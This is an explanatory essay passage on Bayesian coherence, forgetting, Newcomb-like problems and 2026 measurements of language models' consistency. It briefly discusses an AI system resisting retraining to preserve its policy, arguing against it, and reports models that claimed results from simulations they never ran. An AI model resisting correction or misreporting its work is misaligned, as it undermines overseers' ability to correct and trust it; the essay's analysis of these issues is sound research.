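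The standard allows large changes in probability. Suppose one model gives a claim a probability of 0.50 and predicts that a document will move this to 0.10 or 0.90, with equal chances. A second model also starts at 0.50 but predicts a move to 0.53 or 0.55, again with equal chances. Only the second model is open to a diachronic Dutch book, because its expected later probability is 0.54 rather than its current 0.50. A model can also be coherent about one claim and one kind of document but incoherent about others.

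A user can lose from incoherence even if nobody trades against the model. Suppose an agent has time to read one of two documents and wants the one that will leave it less uncertain. If it measures the uncertainty of a credence x by x(1 − x), its present uncertainty at 0.50 is 0.25. It could measure the benefit of reading from this figure, or from the uncertainty of its average later prediction:

| Document | Equally likely later predictions | Benefit measured from the present prediction | Benefit measured from the average later prediction |
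|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 or 0.80 | 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 | 0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01 |
| B | 0.35 or 0.65 | 0.25 − 0.2275 = 0.0225 | 0.25 − 0.2275 = 0.0225 |

The two measures always agree for a coherent agent. Here the first favours document A and the second favours B, so an arbitrary choice of formula determines what the agent reads. Reason and colleagues call a procedure *action coherent* if switching to the average later prediction would leave its choice unchanged. They stress that switching removes the inconsistency but may not improve accuracy, since the average later prediction may be further from the truth than the present one.

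This standard applies only to text that the model treats as evidence. An instruction to write a story from a liar's point of view will change the model's statements, but it is not evidence about whether they are true. A model that expects to be fooled by a manipulative document has no reason to adopt the resulting beliefs in advance.

### Losing memory

Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so it cannot describe an agent that was certain of something and then forgot it. A story by Frank Arntzenius, retold in Schwarz's *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, shows that even the possibility of forgetting is a problem for conditionalization. A traveller may enter Shangri-La only if, once inside, they no longer know how they got there. A fair coin sends them by the mountains or by the sea. If they go by the mountains, they keep their memories of the journey, but if they go by the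 sea, those memories are replaced on arrival with memories of the mountains.

While on the mountain path, the traveller is certain of being on it. Once inside, they know that they would remember mountains whichever path they had taken, so a credence of 1/2 in having come by the mountains seems right. Yet this traveller has forgotten nothing and has learned nothing that counts against having come that way, so conditionalization would keep their credence at 1.

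Titelbaum (2007), in *Unlearning What You Have Learned*, extends the Bayesian framework to give the intuitive answers when an agent loses evidence. Losing evidence is also one of the problems that have led philosophers to rules based on ur-priors, as Meacham explains in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*. The simplest such rule sets the agent's credence in H to P₀(H | E), where P₀ is the ur-prior and E is all the evidence the agent has *now*. A credence can then fall from 1 when the agent loses evidence. A language model restarted with a shorter context behaves similarly, because the same weights respond to whatever text is left.

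An agent that follows this rule can still lose money to a trader with a better memory. Suppose a trader deals at the traveller's own prices in a contract that pays 1 if the traveller came by the mountains:

| Trader's cash | Mountains | Sea |
|---|---|---|
| On the road | Sells the contract: +1.00 | Buys the contract: 0 |
| Inside Shangri-La | Buys it back: −0.50 | Sells it back: +0.50 |
| Total | +0.50 | +0.50 |

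Inside Shangri-La the trader knows something the traveller doesn't, so this is not strictly a diachronic Dutch book. Staying certain of the mountains would not protect the traveller, because someone who came by the sea would be just as certain, falsely, and would pay 1 for a worthless contract. The best protection is a record, because a traveller who could check their account would see which way they had traded on the road and so learn which road it was.

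### How deployed agents forget

Deployed agents routinely lose memory because a language model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Anthropic's engineering guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) explains that when a conversation with its programming agent, Claude Code, approaches this limit, the model writes a summary that keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but drops redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Other agents write notes to files outside the context and read them back later. The guide warns that aggressive compression can remove details that turn out to matter later. In November 2025, OpenAI announced that it had trained a programming model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to compress its history and work across several context windows.

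An agent that reads a summary should ask why the summary contains what it does. Take the medical test from earlier, in which a positive result raises the credence in infection from 0.5 to 0.8 and a negative result lowers it to 0.2. Suppose an agent's summaries always mention positive results but mention only half of the negative ones. If the agent knows that it ran the test, a summary with no result means that the result was negative. An agent that instead treats silence as no information goes back to 0.5. Its average later credence is then

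0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.575,

which is 0.075 more than its present credence. Every statement in the summaries is true, but the agent fails the test of predictive coherence. If the agent also prices bets on what its summary will contain, a trader can take about 7% of its wealth for certain.

A summary can also pass on a decision without the evidence behind it. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein imagine an officer who can see a battlefield and order the artillery to fire, but cannot describe the enemy's position. Similarly, an AI agent can write "do not upgrade this library" before it forgets why. The instruction preserves the decision, but the later agent cannot tell whether a new fact has removed the reason for it, so a short note of the reason is often worth the space.

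### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the best-known example of a plan that forgetting seems to undermine. A driver leaves a bar to go home on a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. Driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at each one the driver cannot remember whether he has already passed the other, so he has to follow the same rule at both.

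If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest when p is 2/3. The best plan is therefore worth 4/3, compared with 1 for always continuing and 0 for always exiting.

Now the driver reaches an exit. Over many drives with this plan, he would reach the first exit every time and the second two thirds of the time, so his credence in being at the first should be 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5. Suppose he reconsiders his whole plan and assumes that he will continue with some new probability r, both here and at any later exit. He calculates

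3/5 × (4r − 3r²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3r) = 1.6 + 1.2r − 1.8r²,

which is highest when r is 1/3. The new plan appears to be worth 1.8 and the old one only 1.6. But a driver who switches to it at the first exit gets 1 on average, which is less than the 4/3 he would have had. His values haven't changed, and he always knew that he would reach an exit.

The error resembles the double counting in Psy-Kosh's marble problem. The driver counts a drive twice if it reaches both exits, once for each exit, and these are the drives in which exiting can turn out well. Yet he also treats r as determining what he does at both exits.

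Suppose he instead judges only his present action and takes it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Leaving the highway is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth

3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

The driver is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, defend this reasoning and conclude that there is no paradox. They argue that the driver controls his action only at the exit where he is, and that he can coordinate his choices only before he sets out. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, they add that the best decision at the planning stage is always also best at the action stage. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove a result of this kind, and generalised thirding relies on theirs.

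In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein accept that the assumption is plausible but deny that it is the only reasonable one. They ask why a driver should think that changing his present action is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. This objection is stronger for software, since a model restarted with the same weights and context has the same probability of taking each action. But this link between the two choices is a reason to compare whole plans by their ex ante value, which gives 2/3 again, and not a reason to give extra weight to the drives that reach both exits.

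Their reply also describes a danger for agents that can rewrite themselves. A program tells the driver the probability with which to continue, then asks whether he wants to replace it permanently with one that continues with probability r. If the program's answer is 2/3, a driver who re-plans as above will accept any r between 0 and 2/3. He would never replace a program that continues with probability 4/9, but that program is a worse one to start with:

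| Probability of continuing | How the driver might arrive at it | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | Chooses the best plan and judges only his present action at each exit | 1.33 |
| 4/9 | Looks for a program that he would never replace | 1.19 |
| 1/3 | Replaces the best plan at the first exit | 1.00 |

A policy is therefore not good just because an agent is willing to keep it. A developer who tested only whether agents would choose to revise themselves would prefer the program in the middle row to the one in the top row.

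The two economists don't allow the driver to keep any record of the exits he passes. If he could make a mark at the first exit, he would get home every time and receive 4, three times the expected payoff of the best plan without a record. An AI agent that restarts after a crash and doesn't know whether it has already sent a payment also needs a record. A log stored outside its context would help it more than a better theory of self-locating belief, provided the log survives the crash.

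Without a log, the agent's beliefs about repeated sessions can cost its user money. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent in Sleeping Beauty's position decides once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time, someone offers it a deal that gains $1.10 after heads and loses $1 after tails. An agent that considers each offer separately will always accept if its credence in heads is 1/2, and refuse if it is 1/3. Always accepting gains $1.10 half the time and loses $2 half the time, an average loss of 45 cents.

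### Changes to the weights

Retraining can change a model's predictions and aims, and the change need not be based on evidence that the model could have assigned a probability to beforehand. Developers may add data, correct a habit or reward different behaviour. Lewis's argument assumes that the agent plans to follow a rule for updating its beliefs, so it doesn't show that a model is irrational when someone else alters it.

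A counterparty can still profit from a change if its direction is predictable. Suppose a model prices a contract at 0.50 before training. A trader who knows that training will raise the price can buy the contract from the model and sell it back afterward, or do the reverse if the price will fall.

| Possible prices after training | What the trader knows | Profit from one contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 or 0.70 | The possible prices | At least 0.10 for certain |
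| 0.40 or 0.70 | They are equally likely | 0.05 on average, with a risk of losing 0.10 |
| 0.30 or 0.70 | They are equally likely | 0 on average |
| 0.30 or 0.70 | Which one is coming | 0.20 for certain |

If the trader's best estimate of the later price is 0.50, neither trade is profitable on average, however large the change will be. In the second row, the trader could make 0.05 for certain only if the model also sold bets on its own retraining at even odds, as the merchant sold bets on the weather. The trader cannot remove the risk if the model never offers such bets.

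The people who correct a model can usually predict the direction of the correction. Suppose a developer finds that a model values a contract at 0.60 when the data support 0.50, and schedules a correction for next month. Anyone who hears of this can sell the contract to the model at 0.60 today and buy it back at 0.50 after the correction. Whoever covers the model's trades loses 0.10. The developer can best prevent this by adjusting the price today or suspending trading until the new version is ready. Cancelling the correction would also prevent it, but the model would then go on overpaying for the contract.

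If a model had information about the planned correction and treated the developer's reasons as reliable, predictive coherence would require it to lower its price to 0.50 at once. But if the model predicted that a saboteur would move its price to 0.50, its situation would be like Ulysses', and predictive coherence would be the wrong standard.

An agent whose aims change can be exploited in a similar way. Suppose an agent holds item B, its current version would pay up to $1 to swap it for item A, and its next version will pay up to $1 to swap back. A trader who foresees this can collect almost $2 and leave the agent holding B again. Each version acts sensibly by its own preferences, but the user whose account paid for both swaps loses the money and gains nothing.

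### Copies acting on one policy

Piccione and Rubinstein mention another way to understand forgetting, which the mathematician John Isbell proposed in 1957. A decision maker who forgets can be seen as an organization whose members share the same interests but act at different times and can't fully communicate. The members receive instructions in advance, which together make up a strategy.

Copies of a language model fit this description well. Suppose a customer-service model wrongly approves a forbidden refund in 5% of attempts, independently each time, and a customer can open a new session after every refusal. The customer has a 92% chance of getting the refund within 50 attempts. This can happen even if every copy has consistent beliefs. A test of single conversations would show a failure rate of only 5%, so the operator has to judge the policy by its results over all the sessions.

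Copies may have read different documents, and they don't need to agree about the facts as long as their responses work well together. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives two reasons why agents may behave alike. They may share an origin, as instances of one base model do, or they may independently find similar solutions to similar tasks. Similarity helps copies cooperate, but it also means that if one makes a mistake, the others probably will too. A successor with different weights may behave less like its predecessor, and an agent can have reason to build a successor that reasons differently, as the example of Alice and Bob showed.

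### What training selects

Copies of a model get their common policy from training, which runs one set of weights on many episodes and adjusts them to increase the average reward. In this sense training selects policies ex ante. It favours a rule for responding to every observation, and the distribution of training episodes acts as the prior. Training can therefore produce an agent that pays Omega, depending on how the algorithm assigns credit for rewards.

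*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies *value-based* reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates the future reward from each action in each situation and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. The paper considers environments that depend on the agent's policy. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the probability that the opaque box contains 10 equals the agent's probability of taking only that box. The transparent box contains 5.

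Under any fixed policy, taking one box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5. The agent's estimates therefore always favour taking both. But the average reward from the whole policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box. The agent learns to take both and earns 5, although it could have earned 10.

Bell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If an agent's value estimates become accurate, it comes to choose the action with the highest estimate, and its policy converges, then that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that no other action looks better to the agent. The theorem also covers counterfactual mugging. When the coin lands tails, paying loses $100 and refusing earns $0. The reward after heads depends on the policy but never enters the estimates for tails, so a value-based agent cannot settle on paying. A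 learner that scored whole policies would compare an average of $4,950 for paying with $0 for refusing, and would learn to pay.

*Policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, can make the same mistake. Bell and colleagues left these methods for future work, but their version of Newcomb's problem is simple enough to check. The standard method compares the rewards of actions under the current policy, so it estimates that raising p changes the average reward at a rate of 10p − (10p + 5) = −5. The true rate is +5, because p also affects what is in the box, which the method leaves out.

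Sometimes the best policy is ratifiable, and value-based agents can find it. In one experiment, Death has predicted how likely the agent is to be in Damascus or Aleppo, and the agent does better in the city where Death is not. If they meet, the agent survives more often in Aleppo. If a is the probability of going to Aleppo, the average reward is 20a − 15a², five times the value of the absent-minded driver's plan. The best policy is therefore to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, the same probability as in the driver's best plan. The agents reliably reached this policy if they reduced their exploration slowly enough.

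The policy may also never settle. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which an even mixture is the only ratifiable policy, but a common type of learner moves away from the mixture whenever it gets close. They prove that its policy almost surely never converges. In their simulations of a rock-paper-scissors game where a loss scores −10 and the opponent copies the agent's probabilities, agents kept cycling between the three moves. This may be better for the agent than settling on the even mixture, which averages −3 per round, because an agent that plays one move 99% of the time nearly always draws.

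Developers can make a similar mistake without any unusual predictor. Bell and colleagues imagine a company whose driverless cars choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style a car is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving looks better. But once the company makes all its cars careful, other drivers learn that they can safely cut in front of them, and journeys take longer. The experiment measured the effects of careful driving on some days, but the company needed to know what would happen if its cars always drove carefully. It could learn this by using a single style throughout whole cities, for long enough that other drivers adapt.

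If a person or another model assigns the rewards, their reasoning also affects how the agent behaves. Oesterheld (2019) analyses an agent that tries to maximize its score from an overseer, who scores each action by its expected utility. The agent's behaviour then depends on both the decision theory it uses to choose actions and the one the overseer uses to evaluate them. In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who thinks that taking one box is the better choice could reward it even if the box turned out to be empty. A developer therefore can't infer how a system will behave in such problems from the learning algorithm alone.

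Later work has looked for learners that avoid these failures. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* cites the 2021 results as a reason to evaluate policies directly, but its agent had nothing to learn in Newcomb's problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies agents that predict their own actions along with their surroundings. It proves that they come close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. The proof assumes that each agent's hypotheses include the true world, with the agent in it. Neither result shows that the methods developers use to train language models will find the best policy when others respond to that policy.

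### Should a corrected system agree with its past self?

Developers could train each version of a system to follow the previous version's policy. The best argument for this comes from cases like Parfit's hitchhiker. If customers expect the next version to break the current version's promises, they won't make long-term deals with either. A company gains little from a system that refuses all blackmail if criminals expect an update to make it more likely to give in. Large unexplained differences between versions may also be a sign that someone has tampered with the weights.

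But the old policy is best only by the old version's prior and values, and a developer who corrects a system has usually stopped trusting one or the other. Requiring the new version to agree with the old policy would preserve the errors that the correction was meant to remove. It could also give the system a reason to resist correction, because an agent that counts every departure from its present policy as a loss has the same reason to prevent retraining as an updating agent has to bind itself before it meets Omega. The betting arguments don't support such resistance, because a trader can't profit from a disagreement between two versions without knowing beforehand which way the model will change.

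Versions of a system can have different beliefs and still provide much of the benefit of consistency. A company can keep a record of its systems' promises and require each new version to honour them, just as the company would honour a contract signed by an employee who has since left. The new version can carry out a deal even if it believes the deal was a bad one. If the developer published corrections promptly and stopped quoting the old version's prices, outsiders would also have little opportunity to exploit a change in beliefs.

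Some valuable policies, such as refusing blackmail or paying Omega, are not promises to anyone. A developer who wants them to survive retraining has to include them in the new version's training or instructions, and decide which prior to judge them by. The developer can then reconsider the choice when the facts change, but a predictor may doubt that the developer will keep the policy, which would reduce its value.

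The case for letting a system defend its old policy is strongest when the change is unauthorized. A model that resisted retraining would resist a thief trying to remove its safeguards, but it would also resist its developer unless it could tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and that judgement may itself need correcting. Access controls on the weights, and tests of each new version against a stored copy of the old one, protect against the thief without relying on the model's judgement.

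## What measurements of current models show

A model's answers to different questions at one time can be consistent with each other, its present predictions with those it will make after an update, and its choices with its beliefs. Researchers tested all three kinds of consistency in 2026, but mostly on different models and never all together.

### The largest sure loss from an update

A model has predictive coherence if its present prediction matches the expected average of its later predictions. This is a test of consistency across an update. Reason and colleagues derive the largest sure loss for an agent that lacks predictive coherence, such as the merchant who ignored bad news.

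The trader looks for a contract that the agent overprices today. The merchant overprices a contract that pays 1 if the ship does *not* dock by Friday. The merchant prices it at 0.50 today, and tomorrow will price it at 0.30 after fair weather or 0.50 after foul, an average of 0.40, so the gap Δ is 0.10. The trader sells the merchant α of these contracts, hedges against the weather, and buys the contracts back tomorrow. The merchant loses αΔ whatever happens.

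The trader can't make α as large as it likes. Suppose the agent starts with wealth of 1 and must always be able to pay the most it could owe on contracts it has sold, without counting any contracts it holds. After tomorrow's trade the agent could owe α, and it has 1 − αΔ left. So

α ≤ 1 − αΔ, which means α ≤ 1/(1 + Δ),

and the largest sure loss is Δ/(1 + Δ).

The trader does best with the contract that has the largest gap. That gap is the *total variation distance*, D, between the present prediction and the average later one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The largest sure loss is therefore D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth, and Reason and colleagues prove that no other set of trades at the agent's prices can guarantee more. The merchant's distance of 0.1 gives a sure loss of 0.1/1.1, or 9.1% of their wealth. The sure loss can't exceed half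 of the agent's wealth, because D is at most 1.

### The incoherence ratio

Researchers can't easily estimate D from a limited number of updates, so Reason and colleagues also define an *incoherence ratio*, Ψ. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the present prediction, r a later prediction and m the average of the later predictions. Then

Ψ = (p − m)² / average of (r − m)².

The numerator measures the part of the change that the model could have foreseen, and the denominator measures how much the later predictions vary with the new data. For other questions, the same formula uses a distance between whole probability distributions.

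| Present prediction | Equally likely later predictions | D | Largest sure loss | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 or 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 or 0.74 | 0.04 | 3.8% | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.53 or 0.55 | 0.04 | 3.8% | 16 |
| 0.50 (the merchant) | 0.50 or 0.70 | 0.10 | 9.1% | 1 |

The two middle rows have the same sure loss, but their ratios differ by a factor of 400. In the row with a ratio of 16, the prediction drifts upward almost regardless of the evidence, while in the row with a ratio of 0.04 it moves mostly in response to evidence. The ratio therefore measures how well a model updates, not how much money a trader could take from it.

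Measuring Ψ requires no real outcomes. The researchers draw imaginary data from the model's own predictions, update the model on them, record its new prediction and repeat. They also use these rounds to test whether a model is exactly coherent. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 and bets each time that the next update will move the prediction in the average direction of earlier updates. The gambler has no advantage against a coherent model and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 is good evidence of incoherence. If the gambler never reaches 20, the model may still be incoherent by an amount too small for the test to detect.

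### Accurate models can update incoherently

Reason and colleagues measured a range of prediction methods on eight tabular datasets, such as credit applications and concrete strength. Methods that condition exactly had ratios indistinguishable from zero, and the test never rejected them.

Accurate models were not always coherent. TabPFN is a neural network that reads a table of examples and predicts the missing entries, much as a language model learns from examples in its context. One or the other of its two versions made the most accurate predictions on seven of the eight datasets. But on all five classification datasets, TabPFN's ratio was at least ten times that of a standard Bayesian approximation that was generally less accurate.

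A Bayesian design did not guarantee good results either. BART, which approximates Bayesian inference by random sampling, had a median ratio of 0.71. That is comparable to the figures for nearest neighbours (0.47) and CatBoost (0.90) on the datasets with numerical targets, although neither of those methods attempts Bayesian inference. The ratio for plain logistic regression was below 0.01. These levels are comparable only within a dataset, but the ranking of methods was similar across all datasets.

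Incoherence also affected decisions about what to learn next. Reason and colleagues tested action coherence with the two formulas from the example of the two documents. The first calculates the benefit of new data from the model's present prediction, and the second from the average of its later predictions. In one experiment, an approximate regression model started with 25 data points and chose 100 more, one at a time. With the first formula, it learned less than it would have by choosing at random, but with the second it did nearly as well as exact Bayesian inference.

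In another experiment, eight approximate neural-network methods chose between batches of data in 1,000 simulated tasks. The two formulas led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the method, but never under exact Bayesian inference. A third standard formula measures how far each later prediction lies from the present one. Its choices differed from those of the average-later formula in only 1% to 20% of decisions, so it may be an easy way to limit the damage.

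The ratio predicted well how much incoherence distorted the comparison between batches, but not how much a wrong choice increased prediction error. Two of the methods were about equally incoherent. For one, the formulas disagreed on 80% of decisions, which added 0.030 nats of prediction error on average. For the other, they disagreed on 26%, which added 0.0035 nats. The error added by a disagreement depended mainly on how accurate the model already was. A developer choosing between models should therefore still test their accuracy on real data, and use the ratio to find out whether poor updating explains a failure.

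### Language models that update in context

None of those experiments used a large language model, but earlier work did. In 2024, Fabian Falck and colleagues showed that language models learning from examples in their context depart from the *martingale property*, another name for predictive coherence. Reason and colleagues cite later studies that found similar failures in approximate Bayesian neural networks and in TabPFN. Leon Chlon and colleagues concluded that language models are Bayesian only on average over the possible orders of the evidence, so a particular order can still mislead them.

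In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether newer models handle successive updates better when they have room to reason. In one task, the model played Twenty Questions to identify a hidden animal from yes-or-no answers. The researchers compared its beliefs with those that Bayes' rule would give, using the model's own estimates of how likely each animal was to produce each answer. The other task, ProteinWorld, uses invented proteins and measurements, so a model can't have seen them in training. The model received a prior over eight proteins and the exact probabilities of every measurement, and had to give the probability of each protein after up to six experiments.

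| Setting | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks, no reasoning | Five open models, including Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 4 31B | Beliefs soon diverge from Bayes' rule, and the true answer ends up with over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian gives it |
| Twenty Questions, with reasoning | Three of the five | Much closer to Bayes' rule, with Gemma 4 31B mostly consistent for up to ten questions |
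| ProteinWorld, with reasoning | The same three | Nearly exact, with Gemma 4 31B matching the ideal Bayesian |
| Harder ProteinWorld, with reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Large errors |
| Harder ProteinWorld, with reasoning and Python | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Close to the ideal Bayesian |

The harder version has no exact formula for the answer, so an agent has to estimate it by simulation. Models without a way to run code recognized this but reported results from simulations they had not run. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation when given a Python environment.

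These results count strongly against the idea that language models can't follow Bayes' rule, and stronger models have appeared since. But ProteinWorld supplies the prior and the likelihoods, so a model can pass by doing a calculation. A user who asks for a forecast, then adds a news article and asks again, supplies neither, so the model has to estimate how likely the article's contents would be if the forecast were right. Twenty Questions is closer to this situation because it tests the model against its own judgements, and reasoning helped less on that task.

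### The same question in different words

Most tests of language models' consistency compare answers given at one time. Andrews and Sarkar gave fifteen models 60 days of returns for a stock and asked about the next day's return. For each stock and day, they asked 14 questions about which of four ranges the return would fall in, such as "below −1" or "not below −1" in units of the stock's usual daily movement. They asked each question in a new session, so the model couldn't see its other answers. They then computed the set of bets, with a total stake of 1, that guaranteed the largest profit.

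In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to a stock's return falling in two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to it falling in either. The two separate probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A trader who splits the stake equally among three bets, buying each range and selling the combined range, makes a third of the difference, or 0.011, whatever the stock does.

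The guaranteed profit, averaged over 100 combinations of stock and day, ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. The fifteen models included some that were much newer and more capable than GPT-OSS-120B, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so greater general ability did not ensure more coherent answers. Each model ran with its provider's default reasoning settings, which may have favoured some models over others.

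The wording experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers added a short note to every question, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that the writer's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes significantly increased the guaranteed profit. The largest increases, to around ten times the original figure, came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the writer admitted knowing little about forecasting but guessed "around 70%". A guess might be weak evidence about a stock, but the same note accompanied questions about opposite events, which can't both have a 70% chance.

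Extra relevant information did not reliably make the answers more coherent. A table of how often the stock's past returns had fallen in each range helped, but a news headline about the company made the answers less coherent, as did instructions for calculating a forecast from the past returns. Averaging five answers to each question made little difference, because 95% of the time the model gave the same answer on every attempt. Asking all 14 questions together almost eliminated the guaranteed profit.

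Filbry and colleagues found the same contrast with questions about politics, technology and other future events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, they could construct a Dutch book in more than half of the cases for nearly every model and type of error. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Models can evidently keep probabilities consistent when all of them are in the same context. A company that answers each customer in a separate session doesn't get this benefit, and a customer can open several sessions and compare the answers.

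Models also contradict themselves on questions other than forecasts. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called ACCoRD, in which separate copies of a model answer philosophical and other conceptual questions. The test checks, for example, that a model never rates "A and B" as more likely than A alone, and that its rankings of options don't contradict one another. The index uses 567 such checks that the researchers approved by hand. In August 2026, even the best models scored well below perfect.

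*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) offers an explanation for at least some of this. Suppose a model learns from equal amounts of text by two authors, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it, and that style identifies the author correctly 60% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.60 in one style and 0.40 in the other. A trader can buy a contract on the claim at 0.40 by asking in one style, sell it at 0.60 by asking in the other, and keep 0.20 whether or not the claim is true. During training, style was evidence of what would come next, but when users choose the style, it is not evidence about the claim. The training objective does not distinguish between these two situations, and more data would not remove the gap.

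Dragonevskiy also measured small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that changing a question's format or negating it allowed guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Training the models against a trader cut the profit from negated questions by a factor of about 100, but in half of the first runs the models stopped giving informative answers. Adding a penalty for miscalibration fixed this in the smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter model, however, became coherent partly by becoming almost certain of nearly everything. A model that always answers 0 or 1 can be perfectly coherent, and so pass a betting test, while being badly wrong.

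### Acting on stated beliefs

Tests of consistency in choice measure whether a model acts on the probabilities it reports. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper from Microsoft, covers 20 datasets. It first obtains a model's probabilities for the possible outcomes, then keeps the evidence fixed while changing what each outcome is worth and how the problem is worded. For instance, a model that puts the chance of rain at 30% should carry an umbrella if getting wet is 5 times as bad as carrying one, but not if it is only 2.5 times as bad. In some problems, the paper replaces the values with irrelevant text, and the model should then conclude that it can't justify either action.

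Fine-tuning made models substantially more consistent, and the improvement often carried over to subjects and wordings outside the training data. The payoffs in these decisions don't depend on what the agent would do in other situations, so updating and updateless agents would make the same choices.

### Newcomb-like questions

Researchers have also asked models about problems in which the two kinds of agent can differ. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about predictors and copies, now called DTBench. According to the research organization Epoch AI, it contains 407 *capability* questions, which have correct answers, and 130 *attitude* questions, which don't. A capability question might be what a certain theory recommends, and an attitude question might be whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

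Current models understand the subject well. In the August 2026 results from Cooper and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, compared with the 40% expected from random guessing. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reproduces one question, which asks whether someone about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should buy a sleep mask. The question is based on the fact that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold.

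Answers to the attitude questions show a trend towards taking one box. The 2024 paper found that models with more general ability, and a better grasp of decision theory, were more likely to do so. In mid-2025, the blogger jacktlab reported in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* that every model tried, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, endorsed taking one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026) extended this informal test to models from early 2026 and added two problems. The models also recommended smoking in the smoking lesion problem and answered 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty.

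These answers don't identify a single theory. Taking one box rules out ordinary CDT, but EDT and FDT recommend it. FDT also recommends smoking, and many defenders of EDT argue that EDT does too in realistic versions of the problem. The answer to Sleeping Beauty fits less well with EDT, since Briggs argues that followers of EDT should be halfers. But all three puzzles are famous, so a model may have learned the popular answer to each without connecting them.

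When asked directly which decision theory they prefer, the models mostly name FDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026), a forum post from August, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose it in all 100 attempts. The post's main experiment shows that training can change such views. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1.

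If the model cooperates with probability c, then against a randomly chosen copy, an attempt that cooperates earns 2c − 1 on average and one that defects earns 2c. The training method rewards each attempt for doing better than the group, so it always favours defection by 1 point. But the group's average reward is c, which is highest when every copy cooperates. Policy-gradient methods make the same error in Newcomb's problem.

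Kimi learned to defect, and it also became 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way, a net change of about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. The result shows that a model's decision theory can shift as a side effect of training for something else. According to the post, however, developers are unlikely to train real products in exactly this way, and nobody knows how large the effect would be in more realistic settings.

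### Hardly any questions separate updating from policy choice

The earlier comparison of six theories showed that choices in the original Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma depend on how an agent evaluates counterfactuals, not on whether it updates. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that signals of similarity to the other player can induce models to cooperate. This is evidence that models treat similar agents' choices as linked, but it doesn't show whether they update, because an updating EDT agent would also treat those choices as linked.

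DTBench has only a few questions on which an updating EDT agent and an updateless agent would disagree. They include counterfactual mugging, Parfit's hitchhiker and a blackmail problem with a predictor. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a forum post about the test results that Anthropic published with its model Claude Opus 4.7, members of the DTBench team broke down the 17 relevant questions on which the model did not fully agree with EDT:

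| What the theories recommend | Questions |
|---|---|
| Updating EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all agree | 13 |
| Updating EDT differs from updateless EDT and FDT | 2 |
| Unclear | 1 |
| The question mentions EDT by name, so EDT and FDT differ | 1 |

On the two questions in the second row, the model gave the updateless answer at least sometimes. This is too little evidence to show a general tendency. The team tentatively plans to add questions that would measure updatelessness separately.

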